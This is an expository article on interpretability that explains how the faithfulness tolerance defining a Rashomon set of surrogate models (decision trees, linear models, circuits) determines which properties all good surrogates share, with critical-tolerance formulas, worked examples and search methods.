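# How the faithfulness tolerance decides which properties all surrogates share

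## Surrogates, faithfulness and the rule of trusting only what they share

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Researchers build surrogates because trained neural networks are hard to read, in part because a network may hold billions of unlabeled numerical weights. A person can follow every step of a short decision tree that gives nearly the same answers, and researchers hope that understanding the tree also teaches something about the network.

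A network rarely has only one good surrogate. Many different trees, or cut-down versions of the network, can imitate it about equally well and still differ on which inputs matter or which parts of the network produce its output. One cautious response is to believe only what all the good surrogates have in common. That requires a cut-off for "good", called the tolerance, and how much the surrogates have in common depends on where that cut-off is set.

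### Three kinds of surrogate

The target network is the network that a surrogate imitates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the usual way to find a surrogate, which is to choose a class of readable models and search it for one that imitates the target closely without being too complicated.

Decision trees are the classic choice of surrogate. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a version in five lines of code. The code trains a small network on labelled data, runs it on every row to get predicted labels, and then fits a tree at most three questions deep to those predictions rather than the true labels. Rule lists, which are series of if-then statements, can also serve as surrogates, and *NN2Rules* (2022) extracts them from neural networks.

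A linear surrogate multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An additive surrogate lets each input contribute through its own curve, so age might matter little up to 50 and a lot afterwards. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to obtain such curves.

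A circuit is part of the target network rather than a separate model built alongside it. Researchers represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and twelve MLP layers, which transform the information at each position (*MechRL*, 2026). A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of these components and connections, with at least one path from input to output. Researchers keep the circuit running and switch off the rest of the network.

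Switching off the parts outside a circuit takes some care, because later components still take input from them. The common method is activation patching. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) illustrates it with subject-verb agreement. The clean input is "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted input is "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. The circuit processes the clean input, while every edge outside it keeps its value from the corrupted input. If the prediction still moves towards a singular verb, the circuit must have caused the shift. Other researchers freeze the outside parts at their average values over a dataset, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

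### Faithfulness, loss and the Rashomon set

Faithfulness is how closely a surrogate reproduces the target network, on a stated measure and set of inputs. For models that output labels, the simplest measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same label. Faithfulness can also be measured by a loss, which *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines as the average penalty for disagreement over the inputs. If the penalty is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the loss is 1 minus the fidelity.

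Circuits usually need a finer measure, because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. One such measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Wu and Tonin's group instead measure how far the circuit's output shifts between the corrupted and the clean input, and divide that by the shift in the full model's output. If the full model shifts by 0.80 and the circuit by 0.72, the faithfulness is 0.9, compared with an ideal of 1.

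Faithfulness in every case measures how well the surrogate matches the network, not the truth. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network trained on medical insurance costs, with an agreement score of 0.92, but underperformed at predicting the costs themselves. *NN2Rules* also measures fidelity separately on the inputs that the network gets wrong, because a surrogate that corrects the network's mistakes doesn't help someone trying to find them.

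Now take all the surrogates in a chosen class G, for instance all decision trees of depth three. One of them has the lowest loss, and it is the best surrogate in the class. (It may still be a bad one, if three questions are too few to capture the network.) The excess loss of any other tree is its loss minus the loss of the best. The tolerance, written ε, is the largest excess loss at which a surrogate still counts as equally faithful. The Rashomon set contains every surrogate that makes the cut:

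R(ε) = {g in G : L(g) ≤ L(best) + ε}

Suppose the best tree disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs, and ε is one percentage point. The set then includes a tree that disagrees on 4.7% but not one that disagrees on 5.2%.

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it in 2001 to describe how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives the definition above, with the loss measured on training data. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites an enumeration of small decision trees for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, which found over 1,000 trees within 1% of the best.

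Breiman was concerned with models of data, where the loss compares a prediction with the observed outcome. For surrogates, the loss has the same formula but compares the prediction with the target network's output. Because the target network is a fixed function that researchers can query on as many new inputs as they like, some reasons that many good models exist, such as a shortage of data, apply less to surrogates.

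Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed studying the whole set of near-optimal models instead of a single member. They measure how much a model relies on a variable by scrambling that variable and dividing the new loss by the old one: a reliance of 1 means that scrambling did no harm, and 2 means that it doubled the loss. They then look for the lowest and highest reliance anywhere in the Rashomon set. (Their set starts from a reference model chosen in advance, not from the best in the class.)

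Fisher's team came close to a surrogate problem in their main application. COMPAS is a proprietary program, closed to outside inspection, that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The team fitted a flexible class of models to the COMPAS scores and asked how much any good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. To extend their findings from the imitations to COMPAS itself, they explicitly assumed that at least one good model in their class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

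### The consensus rule

The cautious rule is to assert only invariants, the properties that every member of R(ε) has. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) states the rule as "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree". For a numerical property, it is enough to check the extreme values in the set. For example, "Every good surrogate relies on age with a score of at least 1.5" is true exactly when the lowest score for age in the set is at least 1.5.

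A single tree within the tolerance can be enough to show that faithfulness doesn't support a claim about the network. Suppose a researcher has a tree that splits first on income, and wants to report that income matters to the network. The only reason to trust the tree is that it imitates the network well. If another tree in the same class is also within the tolerance but never uses income, there is the same reason to trust that one. The measured faithfulness is then compatible with income mattering and with income not mattering, and it gives no reason to believe either. A researcher who reports income anyway is relying on something other than faithfulness, perhaps the random seed or the order in which the fitting algorithm tried its splits. If every tree within the tolerance uses income, it makes no difference which one the researcher found.

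Laberge and his co-authors demonstrate the rule on a toy problem, using models fitted to data rather than surrogates. They made up a function of four inputs in which the first two play symmetric roles and the fourth has no effect. They trained five networks on samples from it and computed how much each input contributed to a particular prediction in each network. The second input ranked above the first in four networks and below it in the fifth. Averaging the networks, or averaging their rankings, puts the second input on top, which is spurious given the symmetry. The consensus rule leaves that pair unranked and keeps the two rankings that all five networks share, in which the first and second inputs each matter more than the third.

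In this example, the one model that differed from the other four had the second-lowest error of the five. A majority vote would therefore discard one of the better models for being unusual.

A more serious objection is that faithfulness need not be the only evidence, and perhaps the simplest surrogate deserves more belief than its rivals. The argument doesn't rule that out, but the researcher then has to defend simplicity as a guide to what the network does. Simplicity also may not narrow down the surrogates enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that sparsity could not single out one explanation even in very small networks. They also raise a pragmatic view, on which several conflicting explanations are fine so long as each one helps to predict or control the network. A researcher who only wants a stand-in that takes little compute to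 reproduce the network's predictions can take that view and ignore the consensus rule, but one who wants to say what the network relies on can't.

### Behavioural and structural properties

Behavioural properties describe a surrogate's outputs. One example is its error rate on a group of people, which anyone can measure by running the surrogate without looking inside. Structural properties describe how the surrogate produces its outputs, for example which inputs or attention heads it uses.

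High faithfulness restricts behavioural properties, though less than one might expect. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) searched for surrogates that look fairer than the model they imitate. One of their measures of unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. On census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, their deep network had a gap of 0.16 between men and women. For the same task, they found logistic regressions (linear models for yes-or-no outputs) that had less than half the unfairness of the models being imitated, with fidelity still above 92%. On three other datasets, fidelity stayed above 96%, 90% and 81% for the same reduction in unfairness.

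A surrogate that disagrees with the network on only a few people can still differ from it substantially in the gap between two groups' rates. Suppose the groups are the same size and the surrogate disagrees with the network on 8% of people. If all the disagreements are in one group and in the same direction, they change that group's rate, and therefore the gap, by 16 percentage points. The maximum change shrinks as disagreement falls, so at 1% disagreement the gap can change by at most two points.

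Structural properties have no such limit. A decision tree can approximate a model well without mirroring its computation, although Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) write otherwise in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) describes a tree that mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still omit forbidden features that the model uses, whenever the other features contain enough information to reconstruct them. If postcode determined race in some dataset, a rule about postcode could reproduce a rule about race without error. In their study of bail decisions, legal and criminal justice experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust a classifier that used race and gender when shown an explanation that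 omitted both than when shown the classifier itself.

Even for circuits, which are made of the network's own parts, zero error can leave a structural property completely undetermined, such as whether a particular connection is part of the circuit. Méloux's team tested this on a network small enough for them to try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

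Results from larger models are a bit more encouraging. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia language models. They varied how common the tokens in the prompts were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections but seemed to compute the same thing. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared across most of the frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This is roughly what the consensus rule would look for, except that the rule requires connections to be shared by all, not just most.

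Whole networks can also behave alike but differ in structure. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 were 100% accurate. By their criterion, the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These are separate networks, not surrogates of a single target, but they make it hard to argue that matching outputs determine how a surrogate works inside.

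### Why "equally faithful" needs a margin

A tolerance is needed because, in practice, hardly any surrogates are exactly as faithful as each other. Kullback-Leibler divergence is continuous, so two different circuits will almost never have exactly the same value. Fidelity does produce ties, because it counts matches, but many of them are accidents of the test set. On 1,000 inputs, fidelity moves in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and two trees that tie there may well differ in fidelity on 100,000.

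There are exceptions. The 85 XOR circuits tie exactly because the task is tiny and the measure covers only the answers. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that turns a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) into one tree with identical outputs on every input. Finding the smallest such tree is computationally hard in general, and the method works for collections of trees, not neural networks.

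Outside such cases, setting ε to zero usually leaves only the best surrogate in the Rashomon set. Every property of that surrogate then passes the consensus rule, because there is no other surrogate to compare it with. In the toy problem from *Partial Order in Chaos*, the five networks had typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62, on a quantity whose standard deviation was 4.91. The researchers saw no good reason to prefer one network over another. If they had kept only the network with the lowest error, they would have accepted its spurious ranking of the second input above the first.

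Which surrogate ranks best depends partly on chance. Wu and Tonin's group report that a leading method for finding circuits returns different circuits when run on a new batch of prompts from the same distribution. An author who calls two surrogates "equally faithful" has accepted some difference in faithfulness between them, whether or not the paper states how much.

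## Why a larger tolerance leaves fewer shared properties

Suppose a researcher raises the excess loss allowed for surrogate trees from one percentage point to two. Every tree that met the old cut-off also meets the new one, and some more trees probably do too. If any of the added trees lacks a property that all the old ones had, that property is no longer shared. No other property can become shared, because any tree that lacked it before is still in the set.

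Suppose two tolerances satisfy ε₁ ≤ ε₂. Any surrogate whose loss is at most L(best) + ε₁ also has a loss of at most L(best) + ε₂, so R(ε₁) lies inside R(ε₂). A property that holds for every surrogate in R(ε₂) therefore holds for every surrogate in R(ε₁), which means that raising the tolerance can remove shared properties but cannot add any.

This argument works for any kind of surrogate and any loss, as long as the kind of surrogate, the loss, the inputs and the property all stay the same while ε changes. When the tolerance increases, the property "every good surrogate relies on age with a score of at least 1.5" may fail while a weaker property, with 1.2 in place of 1.5, still holds. A researcher can report the lowest score in the set at any tolerance, but that score can only fall or stay the same as the tolerance increases.

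Laberge and colleagues measure this shrinkage by computing the share of claims about a prediction on which all good models agree. For a prediction based on 15 inputs, there are 15 possible claims about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, and 105 about which of two inputs mattered more. The share never rises as the tolerance grows, and they use it to choose a tolerance for models of house prices.

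### The critical tolerance of a property

How fast the invariants disappear depends on how good the surrogates without them are. For a property P, take all the surrogates in the class G that lack P and find the one with the lowest loss. Its excess loss is the critical tolerance of P:

c(P) = (lowest loss among surrogates in G that lack P) − L(best)

As long as ε is below c(P), no surrogate without P makes the cut, so P is an invariant. Once ε reaches c(P), that surrogate joins the set and P is no longer shared. (If the losses of surrogates without P approach a lowest value but never reach it, P fails just above c(P) instead.)

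Suppose again that the best tree disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs, and that the best tree that doesn't use income disagrees on 5.5%. The critical tolerance of "uses income" is then 1.5 percentage points. With a tolerance of one point, a researcher can say that every good tree uses income. Raising the tolerance to two points makes that claim false, because the best tree without income now counts as good.

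To find this number, one can delete income from the data, refit the best possible tree and compare the two losses. Analysts often use the same procedure to measure a variable's importance. Fisher and colleagues object that it compares two models, and so doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the variable. That is a fair criticism of it as a measure of reliance, but the comparison does correctly show whether every good surrogate uses income, because that question is about more than one surrogate.

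A property's critical tolerance depends only on the best surrogate that lacks it, however many others also lack it. Laberge and colleagues imagine 1,000 good models, of which 999 support a claim and one contradicts it. They point out that if the contradicting model performs worse than the others, a slightly lower tolerance would exclude it, and all the remaining models would support the claim. If those 1,000 models are the whole class, the claim's critical tolerance is the excess loss of the contradicting model.

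A researcher can rank properties by critical tolerance, and the invariants are those whose critical tolerance is above the chosen ε. Any property that the best surrogate lacks has a critical tolerance of zero, so it is never an invariant. Properties that every surrogate in the class must have are invariants at any tolerance. For example, every tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, but this is a fact about the class and isn't evidence about the network.

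Weaker claims can stay true of all surrogates at larger tolerances. If P implies Q, every surrogate that lacks Q also lacks P, so c(Q) is at least as high as c(P). The critical tolerance of "uses income or savings" may be much higher than that of "uses income", because a tree can often replace income with savings but may do badly without both. When a property stops being an invariant, its opposite doesn't become one. If some trees within the tolerance use income and others don't, neither "uses income" nor "doesn't use income" is an invariant.

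Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, give an example in which the list of shared properties quickly becomes empty as the tolerance grows. The dataset describes 40 winged aphids using 19 variables. The task is to choose, from 3,876 possible sets of four variables, the set that best preserves the structure of all 19, as measured by a loss between 0 and 100. Within 0.59 of the lowest loss, at least one set shares no variable with the best set, so no variable is indispensable. Within 1.66, each of the 19 variables appears in at least one set, so none can be ruled out either. Fourteen published selection methods had produced sets whose losses differed by as much as 7.65, and more than 92% of all possible sets fall within that tolerance.

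### The exact formula for a linear surrogate

For a linear surrogate under squared loss, the critical tolerance has an exact formula. The network outputs f(x) and the surrogate outputs w·x, where w is the vector of weights. Assume the inputs and the network's output all average zero, so the surrogate needs no constant term. The loss L(w) is the average of (f(x) − w·x)², and the weights ŵ minimise it.

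The error of a surrogate with any other weights splits into two parts:

f(x) − w·x = (f(x) − ŵ·x) − (w − ŵ)·x

Squaring and averaging this gives the average square of each part, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because the error that remains under the best weights has no correlation with any input. (If it did, changing that input's weight would reduce the loss, and ŵ wouldn't be the best.) The average square of the first part is L(ŵ), which leaves

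L(w) − L(ŵ) = (w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ)

Here A is the matrix of average products of each pair of inputs. If the inputs are standardised to have mean zero and variance one, A is their correlation matrix.

The Rashomon set contains all the weights for which this expression is at most ε. It is a solid ellipsoid centred on ŵ, or an ellipse if there are only two weights. Changing ε changes its size but not its shape.

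Many properties of a linear surrogate concern a quantity of the form a·w, where a is a list of fixed numbers. With two weights, a = (1, 0) picks out the first weight, and a = (1, −1) gives the difference between them. To find the range of a·w, Laberge and colleagues rescale the weights so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball. On a ball, a linear quantity reaches its maximum at the point that lies furthest in its own direction, and its minimum at the opposite point. In terms of excess loss, the range is

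a·ŵ ± √(ε · aᵀA⁻¹a)

If a·ŵ is positive, then a·w is positive for every good surrogate until the lower end of this range reaches zero. Setting the lower end to zero and solving for ε gives the critical tolerance of "a·w is positive":

c = (a·ŵ)² / (aᵀA⁻¹a)

Coker and colleagues derive the same result for a single regression coefficient. They ask how much loss an analyst would have to sacrifice before the estimated effect of a treatment could be zero. Because they add up the squared errors instead of averaging them, their figure is larger by a factor equal to the number of data points. (When the loss comes from a likelihood, their range is the same as a profile likelihood confidence interval, a standard tool in statistics.)

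The range grows with the square root of ε, so it widens fastest when ε is near zero. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 widens the range by as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.04.

In ordinary regression, the confidence interval around a coefficient narrows as data accumulate. Querying the network on another million inputs will similarly give more precise estimates of ŵ and A, but the ellipsoid for ε = 0.01 won't shrink towards a point, because it contains all the surrogates that imitate the network almost as well as the best one.

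### A worked example with two correlated inputs

Suppose a network scores loan applicants, and a linear surrogate imitates it using two standardised inputs, income and savings, which have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are w₁ = 0.6 for income and w₂ = 0.2 for savings. The matrices are

A = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and A⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For "w₂ is positive", a is (0, 1), so a·ŵ is 0.2 and aᵀA⁻¹a is 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The critical tolerance is 0.2² × 0.19 = 0.0076. For "w₁ exceeds w₂", a is (1, −1), so a·ŵ is 0.4 and aᵀA⁻¹a is (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20. The critical tolerance is 0.4²/20 = 0.008.

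The table gives all four results, with the weights of the best surrogate that lacks each property. The last three columns show the quantity's lowest value in the Rashomon set. The property is an invariant when that value is above zero.

| Property | Critical tolerance | Best surrogate without it | Lowest value at ε = 0.005 | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₂ is positive | 0.0076 | (0.78, 0) | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.53 |
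| w₁ exceeds w₂ | 0.008 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.08 | −0.05 | −1.01 |
| w₁ is positive | 0.0684 | (0, 0.74) | 0.44 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| w₁ + w₂ is positive | 0.608 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

At ε = 0.005, all four properties are invariants. At 0.01, only "w₁ is positive" and "w₁ + w₂ is positive" remain, and at 0.1, only "w₁ + w₂ is positive" remains.

Suppose the network's score has a variance of 1. The best surrogate then explains 61.6% of that variance, and a surrogate that ignores savings and gives income a weight of 0.78 explains 60.8%. If we treat these two surrogates as equally faithful, we can't use them to conclude that the network's score rises with savings when income is held fixed.

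The claim about the sum holds at much larger tolerances. The critical tolerance of "w₁ + w₂ is positive" is 0.608, just below the 0.616 excess loss of a surrogate with both weights at zero, which gives every applicant the same score and explains none of the variance. The best surrogate without the property has weights of 0.2 and −0.2 and explains less than 1% of the variance.

In this example, people with high incomes nearly always have high savings too. Moving 0.1 of weight from savings to income changes a surrogate's output by 0.1 times the difference between the two inputs, which is usually small. Starting from the best weights, this adds only 0.002 to the loss. Adding 0.1 to both weights instead changes the output by 0.1 times the sum of the inputs, which is usually much larger in magnitude, and adds 0.038 to the loss, 19 times as much. Faithfulness therefore determines the total weight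 quite precisely but hardly restricts the split between the two inputs.

If income and savings were uncorrelated and the best weights stayed the same, the critical tolerance of "w₂ is positive" would rise about fivefold, to 0.04, while that of "w₁ + w₂ is positive" would fall from 0.608 to 0.32. A researcher who can query the network could remove the correlation by making up applicants whose income and savings are unrelated. But the loss would then count errors on many applicants of kinds that are rare in reality, such as people with very high incomes and almost no savings. The best weights would probably change too, unless the network is linear.

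### Finding the critical tolerance by search

Most classes of surrogate have no such formula, so the researcher has to solve an optimisation problem by computer. One option is to fix ε and find the lowest and highest values of a quantity over R(ε), which is how Laberge and colleagues check claims. The other is to minimise the loss among surrogates that lack the property, which gives the critical tolerance and therefore the answer for every ε.

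Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, took the second route with models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They found the linear classifier with the lowest error on their training data. Then, for each person, they looked for the most accurate linear classifier that makes the opposite prediction about that person. The increase in error is the critical tolerance of the person's prediction. On one dataset, the increase was at most one percentage point for 44% of people. For one of these people, both classifiers had an error of 32.7%, to one decimal place.

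For surrogates, the same kind of search works for structural properties, which the network's outputs don't reveal. For example, the researcher could require the weight on prior arrests to be zero or negative, then minimise disagreement with the network. Searching over predictions would be of little use, since anyone who wants to know what the network predicts for a person can run it.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, an algorithm that can list small decision trees in order of loss without building every tree first. At each split, it keeps sorted lists of the best subtrees for the left and right branches. Suppose the best subtree has a loss of 0.10 on either side, and the second best has 0.40 on the left and 0.32 on the right. The best combination then has a loss of 0.20, and the next has 0.42, from the best left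 subtree and the second-best right one. SORTD works out further combinations only as it needs them.

A researcher could run SORTD with the network's outputs as the labels and check the trees in order of increasing loss, which includes a small penalty for each leaf. The critical tolerance of a property is the excess loss of the first tree that lacks it. If the first million trees all have the property, its critical tolerance is at least the excess loss of the millionth. This method is feasible only for small trees with yes-or-no inputs. Finding even the best tree is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, and with ten inputs and a depth of four the Rashomon set may contain more than a trillion trees.

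Faster methods don't guarantee finding every tree in the Rashomon set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a heuristic to quickly complete the tree from each possible split, and discards the split if the completed tree exceeds the loss limit. The method regularly recovers almost all of the Rashomon set with far less time and memory. But the heuristic doesn't always find the best completion, so the method can discard a split that leads to a tree within the limit, and that tree might be the only one that lacks a property the others share.

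An incomplete search of this kind gives only an upper bound on the critical tolerance. If it finds a tree without income at an excess loss of two percentage points, the critical tolerance of "uses income" is at most two. It could still be half a point, if the search missed a better tree. Failing to find a counterexample within the tolerance therefore doesn't prove a claim of invariance. (Even the upper bound requires knowing the lowest loss in the class. If the supposed best surrogate isn't really the best, the estimate can come out too low.)

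The error from an incomplete search can be large. Marx and colleagues also tried fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, which takes less computation than an exact search. The good ones gave conflicting predictions for 10% of people, compared with 44% in the exact search. Another common shortcut is to refit trees on random resamples of the data, but Arslan and colleagues found that this turned up orders of magnitude fewer good regression trees than SORTD. Drawing trees at random would almost never find a good one. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even a large Rashomon set, which allows five percentage points of extra error, contains around 10⁻³⁷ percent of the possible trees.

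*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes a way to estimate how much the predicted probability for one person varies among good models. The method trains models that must give the person at least a chosen probability, repeats this for several values, and keeps the models within the tolerance. The resulting range is conservative in the sense that the true range is at least as wide. This makes it safe for demonstrating disagreement but misleading for claiming consensus, because the models left out may be the ones that disagree.

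Laberge and colleagues encounter this problem with random forests. They trained 1,000 trees on census data and considered only forests that average at least 798 of them, because every forest of that size was certain to meet their error limit. For one woman in the data, gender had little importance in any of these forests' predictions of her income. They suggest that a company she sued could argue in court that none of its models relies on gender. But smaller forests can also meet the error limit, and one of those might rely on gender.

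A researcher needs a lower bound on the critical tolerance to assert an invariant. The solver that Marx's team used provides one even if it runs out of time, because it returns an error rate that no classifier with the opposite prediction can beat. If that rate is higher than the tolerance allows, the prediction is an invariant. Fisher and colleagues calculate an outer boundary around the whole class of models, so their range of reliance may be too wide but never too narrow. They do this for linear and kernel-based models, and say the problem is still open for more complex classes such as neural networks.

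There are also usually too many circuits to check them all. Even in GPT-2 small, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose which attention heads and MLP layers to keep. If a head appears in every circuit found so far, the researcher can exclude it and search for the best circuit among the remaining components. A faithful circuit without the head would show that it isn't an invariant. If the search finds only unfaithful circuits, the head may be necessary, or the search may have missed a faithful one.

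## What the tolerance is measured in and measured against

In the earlier decision-tree example, the critical tolerance of "uses income" was 1.5 percentage points. A second researcher with the same network and trees could get a very different number by comparing probabilities instead of labels, or by testing the trees on other inputs. She could also compare each tree with one already in use instead of the best one, or treat the tolerance as a percentage of the best tree's loss. Until a researcher settles all of these choices, "within 1%" doesn't determine which surrogates are in the Rashomon set.

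### The measure

A surrogate can give almost the same probabilities as the network and still give the opposite label. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives the example of two models that split their probability between two classes, one as 0.49 and 0.51 and the other as 0.51 and 0.49. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is 0.0008. If the network gives a class 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.51, the labels match, but the divergence is 0.62, nearly 800 times as large.

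Suppose a network chooses between two answers. On 90 of 100 inputs, it gives its choice a probability of 0.99, and on the other ten, 0.51. Tree A matches the network's probabilities on the 90 inputs but swaps them on the ten. Tree B matches them on the ten but gives the network's choice a probability of only 0.51 on the 90.

| | Label disagreement | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 10% | 0.00008 |
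| Tree B | 0% | 0.56 |

If these are the only two trees in the class, a tolerance of one percentage point of label disagreement leaves only tree B in the Rashomon set, while a tolerance of 0.01 in KL divergence leaves only tree A. If only tree A uses income, then "uses income" is an invariant under KL divergence but false of the best surrogate under label disagreement.

Squared error also depends on units. If a bank rescales its credit scores from 0–10 to 0–100, every squared error becomes 100 times larger. A surrogate's excess loss of 0.005 becomes 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.01 now excludes it, even though only the units have changed. Dividing the loss by the variance of the network's output avoids this.

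Circuit researchers often measure faithfulness with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The usual test case is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A circuit scores 100% if it preserves the full model's logit difference.

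This measure depends on only two tokens, so a circuit can score 100% and still predict badly. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the full model gives logits of 4 to "Mary", 1 to "John" and 2 to "the", while the circuit gives them 2, −1 and 2. The difference between the names is 3 in both cases, but the probability of "Mary" falls from 84% to 49%, and the KL divergence is 0.32. If another circuit is nearly perfect on both measures, this circuit falls within a tolerance of five percentage points of logit difference but outside a tolerance of 0.1 in KL divergence.

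Task accuracy is an even coarser measure. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct whenever the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. By that measure, two circuits in GPT-2 that share only 4.1% of their combined edges both score 100%.

### Which inputs, and average or worst case

Suppose tree A disagrees with the network on 2% of loan applicants under 60 and 20% of older ones, while tree B disagrees on 4% of both groups. If one applicant in twenty is over 60, tree A disagrees on 2.9% overall. Tree B then has an excess loss of 1.1 points, so a tolerance of one point excludes it. If half the applicants are over 60, tree A disagrees on 11%, so tree B is the best surrogate and the same tolerance excludes tree A. A researcher who can query the network at will can use either mix of ages.

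For language models, this choice includes the wording of the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no edges with those from the other. A circuit that meets the tolerance on one group may well miss it on the other, and changing the mix of templates could change which circuits qualify.

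An average can also hide a large error on a few inputs. One surrogate might be off by 0.1 on each of 1,000 inputs, while another is exact on 999 and off by 5 on the last. Their average errors are 0.1 and 0.005. A limit of 0.05 on the average error admits only the second surrogate, while a limit of 0.2 on the largest error admits only the first.

Vidal and Ferry describe two extremes. Most common surrogates only have to agree approximately with the target, and only on a finite set of inputs. At the other extreme, a surrogate has to equal the target at every point in the domain of interest, which amounts to a worst-case tolerance of zero. Querying a network usually can't establish the worst-case error, because the largest error found is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

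### The reference point

The definition of the Rashomon set used so far compares each surrogate with the best one in its class. Fisher and colleagues instead compare models with one chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital's emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. Hsu and Calmon use no reference model at all, and include every model whose loss is at most ε. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, define a set relative to the best model and a set with a fixed ceiling side by side. (Confusingly, "anchored" is their word for the one with the fixed ceiling.)

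Suppose the best tree disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs, a bank already uses a tree that disagrees on 5%, and ε is one percentage point.

| Reference point | Most disagreement allowed | Tree at 4.7% | Tree at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tree | 5% | in | out |
| The bank's tree | 6% | in | in |
| None (absolute ceiling) | 1% | out | out |

With the absolute ceiling, the set is empty because even the best tree disagrees on 4%. Laberge and colleagues note the same thing for regression models. An empty set is useful if it stops the researcher from reporting anything. But every statement is trivially true of all members of an empty set, so a program that applies the consensus rule without checking for an empty set would report every property as an invariant.

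An absolute ceiling makes more sense for surrogates than for models of data. When a model predicts whether people will repay their loans, some of its error comes from luck that no model could foresee, and nobody knows exactly how much. A surrogate imitates a fixed function, so a loss of zero means perfect imitation, and a ceiling of 5% disagreement means the same thing for any network and any class of surrogate. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use a standard of this kind in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, where they look for circuits with 1–2% of the network's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance on a task.

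### Additive and proportional slack

"Within 1% of the best" can describe an absolute or a relative tolerance. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds 0.01 to the best model's loss, so if the best tree disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs, the cut-off is 5%. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) makes the tolerance relative to the best observed loss, so a 1% tolerance gives a cut-off of 4.04%. A tree that disagrees on 4.7% of inputs meets the first cut-off but not the second.

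When the tolerance ε is a proportion of the best surrogate's loss, it allows more slack the worse that surrogate is. If the best surrogate disagrees with the network on 40% of inputs, a tolerance of 10% allows another four percentage points of disagreement, compared with a tenth of a point if the best disagrees on 1%. If some surrogate imitates the network perfectly, the best loss is zero, so no value of ε admits an imperfect surrogate.

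The loss may also include more than disagreement. Arslan and colleagues accept trees whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the best value, and their objective adds a penalty for each leaf. If the penalty is 0.01, a tree with eight leaves that disagrees with the network on 4% of inputs has an objective of 0.12, and so does a tree with four leaves that disagrees on 8%. If 0.12 is the best value in the class, both trees are in the set at any tolerance. They are not equally faithful, since one disagrees with the network twice as often and matches the other's objective only because it has fewer leaves.

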